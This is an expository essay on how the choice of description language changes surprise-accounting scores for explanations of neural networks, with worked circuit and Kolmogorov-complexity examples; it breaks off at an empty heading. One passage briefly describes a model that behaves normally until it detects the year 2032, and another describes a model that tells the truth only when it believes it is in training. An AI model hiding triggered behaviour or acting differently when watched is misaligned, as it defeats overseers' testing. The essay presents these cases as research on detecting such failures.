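# How the Choice of Description Language Affects Surprise Accounting for Neural Networks

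## What surprise accounting measures and where a language enters

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of what a neural network does. Jacob Hilton introduced it in June 2024 in the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An explanation's score is the number of bits needed to specify it plus a measure, also in bits, of how improbable the network's behaviour still is to someone who accepts the explanation. Lower totals are better.

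A neural network is a long calculation that depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, but they can't easily see from the weights why it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internals, but they have never had an agreed test for when an explanation is good enough. On Hilton's account, if a network has memorised a set of facts, a lookup table of questions and answers is a good enough explanation of its behaviour unless another explanation has a lower total surprise, perhaps because it draws on how the network generalises.

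The verdict therefore depends on a count of bits, and we can only count bits after deciding which statements take few bits to express. Here, a description language is the set of statements an explanation may contain, together with the number of bits assigned to each.

### Heuristic explanations and proofs

The explanations ARC has in mind are weaker than proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the difference by comparing two programs. A proof verifier reads a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator reads a statement and any number of arguments, including none, and always returns a best guess. It fills the gaps with default assumptions. The main one is the presumption of independence, which takes the average of the product of two quantities to be the product of their averages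 unless someone has pointed out a connection between them.

Christiano and colleagues' first example is the count of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are independently prime, both are prime with probability 1/(ln N)², which gives roughly N/(ln N)² pairs. The same reasoning gives the same count for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes the known corrections are smaller, raising the estimate by about 30 percent. Christiano and colleagues call such reasoning defeasible, meaning open to revision when more structure comes to light. They also warn that the probabilities express only the uncertainty due to chance and make no allowance for structure that everyone has overlooked, which is also true of surprise accounting.

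ARC accepts this weakness because proofs about networks scale badly. A proof must bound every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Hilton illustrates the problem with work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds. The longest checked every input, and the shortest showed only that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. Gabriel Wu then drafted a heuristic explanation of the same network that approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy.

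The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now often uses the term "mechanistic estimate". *AlgZoo*, its January 2026 post on very small trained networks, treats the term as nearly synonymous with "heuristic explanation". A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the structure of the network, whereas sampling infers overall performance from individual examples. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of wide multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, in this way. The method never runs the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling. However, the networks in that work have random weights, and Hilton expects trained networks to be much harder.

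The main practical reason to want such estimates is to predict rare failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified case in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knows the three-part structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million samples in total. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, which no ordinary test would reveal. In early experiments on transformers of one to four layers, a method that used the models' internals did better than naive sampling but worse than methods that searched for bad inputs from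 outside the model.

ARC also hopes to use explanations for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) gives the two uses different targets. The first requires an explanation of a rare, high-stakes failure, and the second requires an explanation of some chosen behaviour. Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) presents the two aims as closely related. If researchers knew why a model's answers are good on its training data, they could predict where the answers will stop being good, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

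### The two terms

Hilton's formula is short:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the total surprise, in bits, of everything in it about the system that could have been otherwise. Hilton describes it as the number of times the explanation just "worked out" for no apparent reason, or as its number of free parameters. The surprise given the explanation is how improbable the behaviour remains once one accepts the explanation. These two terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but the surprise terms are both measured in bits and so can be added.

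A coin example shows the trade-off between the surprise of an explanation and the surprise it leaves in the data. Someone draws a coin from a bag, tosses it 100 times and gets 100 heads. With no explanation, the default is a fair coin, and the record has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which is 100 bits of surprise. If the explanation is that the coin has heads on both sides, the record is no longer surprising, but the explanation adds surprise of its own, and the amount depends on how common such coins are in the bag. If the explanation is instead that the coin is weighted to land heads 90 percent of the time, the record still has 100 × log2(1/0.9) ≈ 15.2 bits of surprise.

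In bag A, one coin in 64 is weighted and one in 1,024 has two heads. In bag B, one in four is weighted and one in 1,048,576 has two heads.

| Explanation | Total with bag A | Total with bag B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 100 = 100 bits | 0 + 100 = 100 bits |
| A copy of the record | 100 + 0 = 100 bits | 100 + 0 = 100 bits |
| Weighted coin | 6 + 15.2 = 21.2 bits | 2 + 15.2 = 17.2 bits |
| Two heads | 10 + 0 = 10 bits | 20 + 0 = 20 bits |

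The tosses are the same in both columns, and the winner is different.

The second row shows why the score needs its first term. Copying out the record removes all the leftover surprise but explains nothing, so the first term should add as much surprise as the copy removes. Christiano and colleagues made the same point in 2022 about exhaustive proofs. If a circuit outputs 1 on every input, one can prove it by checking every input, but the success of all those checks is just as surprising as the original claim.

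In replies to readers of the 2024 post, Hilton uses the term "reference class" for the population of systems from which the given one counts as a random draw. In this example, the reference class is the bag, and it determines how surprising each fact about the system is. A coin may come from a real bag whose contents could be counted, but a trained network comes from a training run, so the explainer has to choose a population to compare it with. Hilton says that the choice is arbitrary, and that this is one obstacle to making surprise accounting formal.

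### Bits, code lengths and priors

An outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise. A certain outcome carries none, a fair coin toss carries 1, and an event with odds of one in 1,024 carries 10. Because probabilities multiply where their logarithms add, the total surprise is itself the logarithm of a single probability:

log2(1/P(explanation)) + log2(1/P(behaviour given explanation)) = log2(1/P(both))

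The explanation with the lowest total surprise therefore has the highest joint probability with the behaviour. In Bayesian terms, it is the most probable explanation given the evidence, under the prior implied by the explanations' description lengths.

Bits also measure the length of messages, and this is how a language comes to carry a prior even when nobody meant to choose one. Take a code that assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible statement, and suppose that no string is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a statement ends. The Kraft inequality, which Leon Kraft proved in 1949, limits how short the strings can be. If their lengths are l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, then

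2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1

We can prove this by tossing a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stopping when the result spells one of the strings. A string of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). No two strings can come up in the same run, because no string is the beginning of another. The probabilities of all the strings therefore sum to at most 1.

A statement with a code of length l has an implied probability of 2^(−l). Four statements with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 have implied probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1. If the sum is less than 1, the code wastes space and could be shortened. Conversely, any probability distribution has a code whose lengths are log2(1/p), rounded up to whole bits. Choosing a description language therefore means choosing a prior. An engineer who writes down each weight of a network as a 16-bit number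 implicitly treats all 65,536 possible values as equally likely.

Under the inequality, giving some statements shorter codes forces others to have longer ones. If someone gives a second statement in the example a one-bit code, the first two use up the whole sum and leave no room for the other two. This limit matters only if the language is fixed before the explainer looks at the system, or if the choice of language also adds bits to the total. Otherwise, someone could choose the bag after seeing the coin, pick one containing only two-headed coins, and specify the coin in zero bits. This matters for Hilton's wish, in the same replies, to allow explanations that use other reference classes, several at once, or "subjective" ones with no precise prior behind them. If moving between classes adds no bits, the code lengths need not correspond to any probability distribution, and a low total would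 mean little.

### Minimum description length and the Bayesian information criterion

Statisticians have used two-part scores of this kind for decades. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, one picks the model that gives the shortest combined message: first the model, then the data encoded with the model's help. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published the same year, is an approximation with a similar shape. For a model with k parameters, n data points and a best-fit likelihood L, it amounts in bits to

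(k/2) × log2(n) + log2(1/L)

The first part charges for parameters and the second for leftover surprise. Hilton notes the close resemblance to surprise accounting.

The prior matters more when comparing complete explanations of a network than it does in Schwarz's approximation. The approximation drops every term that does not grow with n, including the prior over the parameters. With enough data this is harmless. In the coin example, the weighted coin would leave 152 bits of surprise after 1,000 heads, and the two-headed coin would win with either bag. But more data cannot separate two explanations that both leave no surprise. If the rival to the two-headed coin were a conjuror who can toss heads at will, both explanations would fit a record of any length perfectly, and the choice would depend only on how many bits it takes to specify each one. The same is true of any two complete explanations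 of a network.

When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, Hilton answered that they share a motivation but address different problems. Minimum description length selects a model for a set of data, whereas surprise accounting evaluates explanations of an existing model. Hilton gave the example of a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 of its inputs. Given those 256 results as data, minimum description length would select a far simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. The simpler circuit summarizes the results well but doesn't explain why the original circuit never outputs FALSE.

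The reply also shows that the prior in surprise accounting has to cover systems that could have stood in place of the given one, such as other circuits with the same layout or other networks with the same architecture. The prior is used to measure how surprising it is that this system has the particular gates or weights that produce the behaviour. In model selection, by contrast, the prior covers candidates for describing the data, and the statistician is free to discard all but one.

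### Where the language enters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not settled on such a prior. Its October 2024 overview described surprise accounting as "an informal framework with many missing details". In June 2026, ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, said that ARC still lacked a good way to encode structure and that its best guess was some form of compression. The choices come up in five places.

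An explanation of a circuit has to specify its gates, and the number of bits needed to specify each one depends on how many kinds the language allows. A gate takes 1 bit if AND and OR are the only options and equally likely, and 4 bits if all sixteen possible functions of two inputs are equally likely.

In a neural network, the corresponding facts are the numerical values of the weights. The number of bits needed to state them depends on how many digits the explanation gives and on which values have short descriptions in the language, such as zero or a value that another weight already has.

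Explanations of larger networks usually refer to features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as a curve in an image. A network does not come with a list of its features, so somebody has to construct one. Hilton suggests that an explanation could include a learned model of the network's activations, whose free parameters would count towards the total surprise.

**Reasoning steps.** In *AlgZoo*, rewriting a network in an exactly equivalent form adds no bits to an explanation's surprise, because the step does not depend on the values of the weights. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds 1 bit. An explanation's surprise thus depends on which conclusions a reader can draw in the language without adding bits.

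The number of bits to explain depends on the behaviour in question, which could be that a network is always right, that it is right at least 99 percent of the time, or that its average loss, the error measure that training reduces, has a particular value. Christiano and colleagues encountered this issue in an early version of the score, which used the length of an argument as a stand-in for its surprise. They conjectured that every true statement has an argument whose length plus leftover surprise is less than the length of the statement, with an allowance for a constant and for any misleading arguments already considered. Both lengths depend on the language, so stating the same behaviour in more words raises this limit and makes it easier to meet.

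## One circuit scored under several gate languages

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post scores several explanations of one small circuit, which is simple enough to score again under other description languages. The circuit takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its AND gates output TRUE if both of their inputs are TRUE, and its OR gates output TRUE if at least one input is. Some wires carry a NOT, which flips the signal. The circuit's two halves have the same shape and take the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the outputs of those four, and one gate combines the outputs of those two. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit has 15 gates and 30 places for a NOT.

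Apart from this layout, the arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. The task is to explain why.

### Four explanations

With no explanation at all, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise.

Hilton's first explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE now carries only log2(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit:

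1 + 256 × log2(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

This falls well short of a proof, but it removes more than half of the surprise.

The next explanation adds a pattern in the NOTs. Each wire in the top half pairs with the wire in the same place in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, for a total of 15. Exactly one wire has a NOT in each of the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, while in each of the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. It takes 1 bit to specify whether the two wires in a pair are the same or different, so the pattern takes 15 bits.

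The explainer learns that the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between the two wires of a pair measures how much they disagree. It is the average product of their signals, with TRUE counted as +1 and FALSE as −1, so it is −1 if the wires always disagree and 0 if they disagree half the time. For the first eight pairs it is −1, because one wire carries an input and the other carries its negation.

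Further in, the correlation depends on the gates, and at this stage nobody has noticed anything about those. Hilton treats each as an AND or an OR at random, and says that the correlation halves with every layer. Roughly, it survives if a gate and its counterpart are of different kinds and disappears if they are of the same kind. He leaves the precise argument to the reader, and it is short. In the ±1 notation,

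AND(a, b) = (a + b + ab − 1)/2

OR(a, b) = (a + b − ab + 1)/2

If each input of a gate has correlation r with its counterpart in the other half, the average product of the two gates' outputs is (1 + 2r + r²)/4 when the gates are of the same kind and (−1 + 2r − r²)/4 when one is an AND and the other an OR. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is r/2. A NOT on both wires of a pair flips both signals and does not change their product. The correlation therefore halves with each layer of gates, from −1 at the inputs to −0.5 after one layer, −0.25 after two, and −0.125 at the final OR.

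An OR gate outputs FALSE only if both inputs are FALSE. With a correlation of −0.125 this happens with probability (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, so the gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The score is

1 + 15 + 256 × log2(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

Fifteen bits of observation have improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

The last explanation adds a pattern in the gates. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), and NOT (A OR B) is the same as (NOT A) AND (NOT B). Applied layer by layer, they show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR can't output FALSE. The seven pairs of gates cost 7 bits and no surprise remains:

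1 + 15 + 7 + 0 = 23 bits

Hilton could be confident that the circuit had no further structure because he had built it himself. He chose the seven gates and 14 possible NOTs of the top half at random, made a negated copy with De Morgan's laws, and joined the halves with an OR. He proposes comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Here they differ by one bit. Of the circuit's 45 binary choices (15 gates and 30 places for a NOT), Hilton made 21 at random and his design determined the other 24. This is one bit more than the explanation's surprise because his design puts no NOT on either wire into the final gate, while the explanation needs only that both wires have a NOT or neither does.

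### The price of an OR gate

A reader of the post asked why the OR gate counts as only 1 bit. They guessed that Hilton was considering only AND and OR and treating them as equally likely, and added that an explanation must also specify which gate it is about. Hilton confirmed the guess and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. His reference class is circuits with this layout where a coin toss for each gate decides between AND and OR, and a coin toss for each wire decides whether it has a NOT. He said ARC was preparing a paper on this obstacle and related topics, but that the core issue remained unresolved.

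His reply did not address the point about specifying the gate. Specifying one gate among 15 takes log2(15) ≈ 3.9 bits. All three explanations use the same final OR, so adding these bits would raise their scores equally without changing their order.

The most likely candidate for the promised paper is *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which came out four months later. It starts from the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One way to make this precise is to require the errors to average zero over some distribution of similar problems. That distribution serves as a reference class, and the choice of distribution matters even for one of the paper's simple examples, the expression 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with an average of 0. The estimate 3c₂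 ignores the first term and is still right on average. If c₁ had an average of 1, the same estimate would be too low by 2 on average.

Christiano and colleagues eventually reject this approach. Computing the linear regression weights for combining two estimates is intractable even in a simple problem about products of normally distributed variables. In another problem, the combined estimate can be negative for a quantity that is plainly positive. They suggest that the greatest limitation may be the "seemingly arbitrary" choice of distribution, and they would like a "distribution-free" account instead. They mention surprise accounting only as a possible way to penalize poor arguments, such as one that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones.

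In its summary of the paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) dates most of the work to 2023 and leaves open which formalization is right. ARC does not present the paper as the one Hilton promised, but nothing it has listed on its blog since then looks like a closer match. When ARC used surprise accounting again in *AlgZoo* in January 2026, it referred readers back to the 2024 post. Hilton's core issue seems no closer to being resolved.

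### Other prices for the same circuit

Hilton scored the circuit under one reference class only. The scores that follow are new calculations, which apply his method to other classes.

If each wire carries a NOT with probability only 1/4, the wires in a pair match with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625 and differ with probability 0.375. A "same" pair then takes 0.678 bits and a "different" pair takes 1.415. The NOT pattern has seven "same" pairs and eight "different" pairs, so it takes 16.07 bits instead of 15. This raises the total for the explanation that uses the pattern to 108.24 bits, more than the total for the explanation that notes only that the final gate is an OR.

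A small change in the bit counts reverses this order. Under Hilton's counts, describing the NOT pattern takes 15 bits and reduces the leftover surprise by 15.08 bits. If the description took more than about 1.005 bits per pair on average, including it would increase the total. This happens once the probability assigned to a NOT falls slightly below 0.4, and we can't determine from the circuit whether 0.5 or 0.39 is the right figure.

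A larger change is to allow all sixteen functions of two inputs as gates, including "exactly one input is TRUE" and "ignore the second input". Suppose that all sixteen are equally likely and that a NOT is part of the gate it feeds. Naming the final OR now takes 4 bits, for a total of 110.25 bits. Completing the De Morgan pattern means specifying each of the seven gates in the bottom half, which takes another 4 bits per gate, so the full explanation takes 4 + 7 × 4 = 32 bits.

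This language has no separate NOTs, so the explanation based on NOTs has no natural counterpart. An explainer could construct a substitute by narrowing each gate in the bottom half to the two functions that the NOT pattern would allow, but nobody who started from this language would have a reason to do so. The substitute takes 3 bits per gate to specify and leaves as much surprise as before, for a total of 116.17 bits.

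| Explanation | Hilton's prices | NOT on a wire with probability 1/4 | Sixteen kinds of gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR | 107.25 | 107.25 | 110.25 |
| Final OR and NOT pattern | 107.17 | 108.24 | 116.17 (substitute) |
| Full De Morgan pattern | 23 | 24.07 | 32 |

Another reader of the post suggested adding one bit per circuit to indicate whether it uses only AND and OR or the whole range of gates. The full explanation would then take 24 bits in the richer language, since after that one bit the explainer could use Hilton's bit counts.

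A language can also make the pattern itself cheap. Suppose that it has a single term for "the bottom half is a negated copy of the top half", and that the reference class gives this even odds. The winning explanation then costs about 2 bits, one for the final OR and one for the copy. Among Hilton's random circuits, the same pattern turns up about once in 4.2 million draws, which is where his other 22 bits come from. Yet the circuit was not a random draw. Hilton designed it to contain a negated copy, and someone who expects a worked example to have a neat solution could reasonably assign the copy a price much nearer to 1 bit than to 22. (A term for "always outputs TRUE" would be cheaper still, but it would only name the thing to explain.)

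Restating the behaviour can change the order of the explanations even when every gate and wire still counts for the same number of bits. In another reply to a reader, Hilton said that the 23-bit explanation is probably still the best one if the behaviour is that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 percent of inputs, which allows at most two FALSE outputs out of 256. With no explanation, the score falls from 256 bits to about 241. The final OR alone scores 95.4 bits, and the final OR with the NOT pattern scores 95.8. The 23-bit explanation is still the best, as Hilton expected, but the final OR alone now ranks second and the final OR with the NOT pattern third, the reverse of their earlier order.

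### Cheaper explanations under the original prices

Even by Hilton's own bit counts, the full De Morgan pattern is not the shortest complete explanation, because it includes more than the conclusion needs. Suppose one gate takes A and B, its counterpart takes NOT A and NOT B, and an OR joins their outputs. The result is always TRUE if one gate is an AND and the other an OR. It is also always TRUE if both are ORs, since A, B, NOT A and NOT B can't all be FALSE. The result can be FALSE only if both gates are ANDs.

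The same holds throughout the circuit, except that two ORs are the bad combination wherever an odd number of NOTs lies between the gates and the final output. Given the final OR and the NOT pattern, it is therefore enough to check that none of the seven pairs of gates is the bad combination. A random pair passes this check with probability 3/4, so each check costs log2(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The total is

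1 + 15 + 7 × 0.415 ≈ 18.9 bits

and no surprise remains. Hilton was right that the circuit has no further structure to find, but an explanation can also get a lower score by relying on weaker facts. Whether this one is available depends on the language. If the only possible statements about two gates are "same kind" and "different kinds", there is no way to rule out just one combination, and the best score stays at 23 bits.

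The weakest fact that guarantees the behaviour is that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Its surprise depends on how common such circuits are in Hilton's reference class, and they are very common.

A circuit of this kind needs an OR at the end, and its bottom half must output TRUE whenever its top half outputs FALSE. Because NOTs are as likely as not, the odds are the same if we ask for the bottom half to output TRUE whenever the top half outputs TRUE. Let q be the probability that two random pieces of circuit, with the same shape and the same inputs, stand in this relation. For two wires carrying the same input, q is 1/2, since they either match or are opposites. For pieces one layer deeper, there are four equally likely combinations of last gates:

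- If both are ANDs or both are ORs, the relation must hold for both pairs of inputs to those gates, which has probability q².
- If the first is an AND and the second an OR, it is enough for the relation to hold for one pair, which has probability 2q − q².
- If the first is an OR and the second an AND, the relation never holds.

The average is (2q + q²)/4. Three layers of gates take q from 0.5 to 0.3125, then 0.181, then 0.098. Half of the circuits end in an OR, so about 4.9 percent of all circuits always output TRUE, which corresponds to 4.3 bits of surprise.

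This figure is hard to reconcile with the 256 bits at the top of the table. The 256 bits come from treating the outputs as independent coin tosses, following the presumption of independence. But the outputs of a single circuit depend on the same few gates, so they tend to agree far more often than coin tosses would. Someone who drew circuits from Hilton's reference class and tested them would soon stop being surprised by one that always outputs TRUE. The starting score therefore depends on which consequences of the layout the reasoner has worked out, and a reasoner who had worked out all of them would need no explanation.

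ARC had a related difficulty when it tried to formalize the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. According to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC first used this same behaviour, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, as the coincidence. ARC dropped it partly because, under some of the most natural distributions, most random circuits have a constant output, which makes the behaviour "not surprising at all".

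ARC switched to reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. These circuits take in 3n bits and output 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a probability of about 2^(−n) of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is roughly e^(−2^n). The real share of circuits with the property is much higher, as ARC acknowledges in the post, because circuits are not truly random permutations. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property. Even so, ARC argues that a random circuit is so unlikely to have the property that any circuit with it should have special structure that explains why. ARC conjectures that a reasonably short string can describe that structure to a verifier.

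### The size of the lead

The full pattern beats Hilton's other explanations in every language tried. With his bit counts, it leads by about 84 bits. Compared with the final OR alone, it adds 22 facts and removes 106.25 bits of leftover surprise, so it would lose only if those facts took more than 4.8 bits each on average. The language with sixteen kinds of gate uses 28 bits for all 22. The two middle explanations are only 0.08 bits apart, so a small change in the assumed frequency of NOTs can reverse their order.

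Much of that lead comes from the number of inputs. For a circuit of the same design with N inputs, where N is a power of 2, the full De Morgan pattern scores 3N − 1 bits and the final OR alone scores 1 + 0.415 × 2^N. The second score grows much faster but starts smaller. With four inputs, the full pattern scores 11 bits and the final OR 7.6. Even the looser version of the pattern, at 9.2 bits, is worse than the final OR alone, which gives each output a one in four chance of being FALSE. With two inputs, the full pattern scores 5 bits, which is worse than the 4 bits for no explanation at all.

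The smaller circuits always output TRUE for the same reason as the large one, and De Morgan's laws prove it for them too. If the language has a one-bit term for a negated copy, the full pattern takes about 2 bits to describe and is the best explanation with two, four or eight inputs. With eight inputs, it is also the best of Hilton's explanations under his own bit counts. With four inputs it is not, because the whole behaviour has only 16 bits of surprise and the proof takes 9 more bits under his counts than with the one-bit term.

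## What a change of universal language can and cannot alter

Each gate language tried on the circuit was a small list of permitted statements, and the totals differed between languages. We could instead use a programming language, in which an explainer can define any gate or pattern available in another language. A language is universal if we can write any computer program in it. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much the length of a description can differ between two universal languages.

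### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a string x, relative to a universal language U, is the length in bits of the shortest U program that prints x. A string of a million 0s has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that copies it out. An explanation is also a string, so its complexity could serve as the first term of total surprise. A pattern would then add the length of the shortest program that states it, however rare the pattern is among random circuits.

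Andrei Kolmogorov published the definition of Kolmogorov complexity in 1965 and observed that changing the language changes the complexity by at most a constant. Ray Solomonoff had proved essentially the same result a year earlier, as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* The proof of this result, known as the invariance theorem, takes a few lines.

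Let U and V be universal languages. We can write an interpreter for V in U, which is a program that reads any V program and carries it out. Suppose that the interpreter is c bits long. Take the shortest V program that prints x and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is a U program that prints x and has c + K_V(x) bits. The shortest U program for x can't be longer than that, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

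In the same way, an interpreter for U written in V, with a length of d bits, gives

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d

Neither c nor d depends on x, so a change of language adds at most the length of one interpreter to the description, however long the string is. The same principle applies to the one-bit flag for circuits that use only AND and OR, which raised the De Morgan explanation from 23 bits to 24.

As *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes, mathematicians commonly leave out the universal language U and speak of "the" Kolmogorov complexity of a string. This is harmless in theorems about long strings, which mostly hold only up to a constant, but it matters for small differences. Bauwens and colleagues point out that some universal languages make every complexity an even number, and others make every complexity odd.

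### How large a lead has to be

The two inequalities tell us when a ranking survives a change of language. Write T_U(1) for the total surprise of explanation 1 in language U, meaning its Kolmogorov complexity plus the surprise it leaves. The second part is the same in every language, because it depends only on the probability that the explanation gives to the behaviour. Moving from U to V can therefore raise the total of explanation 1 by at most d and lower the total of explanation 2 by at most c:

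T_V(1) ≤ T_U(1) + d

T_V(2) ≥ T_U(2) − c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

T_V(2) − T_V(1) ≥ T_U(2) − T_U(1) − (c + d)

If explanation 1 leads by more than c + d bits in U, it also leads in V. A smaller lead may or may not hold in V, and the theorem gives no reason to expect either outcome.

No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers would have to compare the shortest descriptions they had found. The same margin applies to the lengths of those descriptions, provided that researchers who find a description in one language also count its translation into the other.

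Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could pick a universal language without being arbitrary, but he guessed that for reasonable choices, constants such as c and d would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. If so, he thought, the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes.

If each interpreter takes 200 bits, the theorem guarantees that a lead will survive a change of language only if the lead exceeds 400 bits. The worst score in Hilton's circuit example is 256 bits, so no lead there is large enough, including the 84-bit lead of the full De Morgan pattern. The theorem also does not settle how rival explanations rank for the ten-parameter network to which the Alignment Research Center gives a total of 40 bits.

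The choice of language matters less when comparing explanations of larger behaviours, at least when one of the explanations is incomplete. For a circuit of the same design with 16 inputs, noting only the final OR leaves about 27,200 bits of surprise. The De Morgan pattern leaves none, so its total would still be far lower if it took several hundred bits to state.

For a network with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, the weights alone take up 16 trillion bits. If one explanation beat another by 1 percent of that, it would be ahead by 160 billion bits. Even a 100-megabyte interpreter, which is 800 million bits, could not reverse the order of the two explanations.

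But a change of language can still reverse the order of two long explanations if the difference between their lengths is small. If two explanations of a huge network differed only in one component, by 50 bits, their order would be as exposed to the choice of language as any order in the circuit example. A network's explanations can also be shorter than its size suggests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that a short program and a random seed would in principle reproduce AlphaZero, a game-playing network that needed no training data.

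The constants do not matter in some of the Alignment Research Center's other work. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most proportional in length to the network's number of parameters, that lets a mechanistic estimate match sampling. An appendix treats the network as a program for one universal machine, which adds a constant number of bits that depends only on the architecture. This does not affect the conjecture, which limits length only up to a constant multiple. Such a constant can matter in surprise accounting, which ranks explanations by their exact number of bits.

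### Parity in restricted languages

The theorem applies only if each language can express an interpreter for the other. Most languages for describing circuits can't, and the gap between their description lengths may grow without limit. The standard example is parity, the function that outputs TRUE if an odd number of its n inputs are TRUE.

In a language with XOR gates, which output TRUE if exactly one of their two inputs is TRUE, checking whether an odd number of n inputs are TRUE takes n − 1 gates. Each gate merges two signals into one, until a single signal is left.

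With only AND, OR and NOT, we have to build each XOR from parts:

A XOR B = (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B)

This mentions A twice and B twice. In a formula, each gate's output can go to only one place, so every mention needs its own copy. Doubling the number of inputs therefore multiplies the number of mentions by four. One input takes 1 mention, two take 4, and n take n² whenever n is a power of 2. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that no formula of this kind can use fewer. His lower bound is the square of the number of pairs of input combinations that differ in one place and give different outputs, divided by the product of the number of combinations that give TRUE and the number that give FALSE. For eight inputs, this is 1,024² / (128 × 128) = 64.

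A still narrower language allows only an OR of ANDs, which lists the cases in which the output is TRUE. Each case must mention every input, because flipping an omitted input would change the parity while the case still applied. Each case therefore covers only one combination of input values, so the list needs 2^(n−1) cases.

To compare these in bits, suppose we explain a network by giving a circuit that it carries out. As in Hilton's example, the wiring takes no bits. A gate takes 4 bits if all sixteen kinds are available, and 3 bits if it must be an AND or an OR with an optional NOT on each of its two inputs. In the OR of ANDs, each input to each AND takes 1 bit, which specifies whether it has a NOT.

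| Language | Size for n inputs | Size for 8 inputs | Bits for 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen gates, including XOR | n − 1 gates | 7 gates | 28 |
| AND, OR and NOT, outputs reusable | 3(n − 1) gates | 21 gates | 63 |
| AND, OR and NOT, no reuse | n² − 1 gates | 63 gates | 189 |
| OR of ANDs | 2^(n−1) cases | 128 cases | 1,024 |
| Plain list of outputs | 2^n outputs | 256 outputs | 256 |

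Parity has a lower total than the plain list in the first three languages. In the fourth, which allows only ORs of ANDs, its total is 768 bits higher than the list's. By Hilton's criterion for lookup tables, a researcher confined to that language would conclude that the network had memorised 256 answers. With four inputs, the plain list takes 16 bits, and only the language with XOR gives a lower total, 12 bits.

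The second and third rows of the table show how much reusing an earlier result can shorten a description. Both rows use the same gates, but the circuit in the second row can compute A XOR B once and use it wherever it is needed, so its description grows in proportion to n instead of n². In a universal language, a loop can compute parity for any number of inputs, and the only part of the program that grows is the encoding of n.

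ARC has not said whether its explanations will be written in a universal language. *Competing with sampling* expects them to be in "some kind of formal language". If that language is a fixed menu of statements about weights, the invariance theorem gives no assurance about its rankings, however large the network or the lead.

### Languages built to favour one answer

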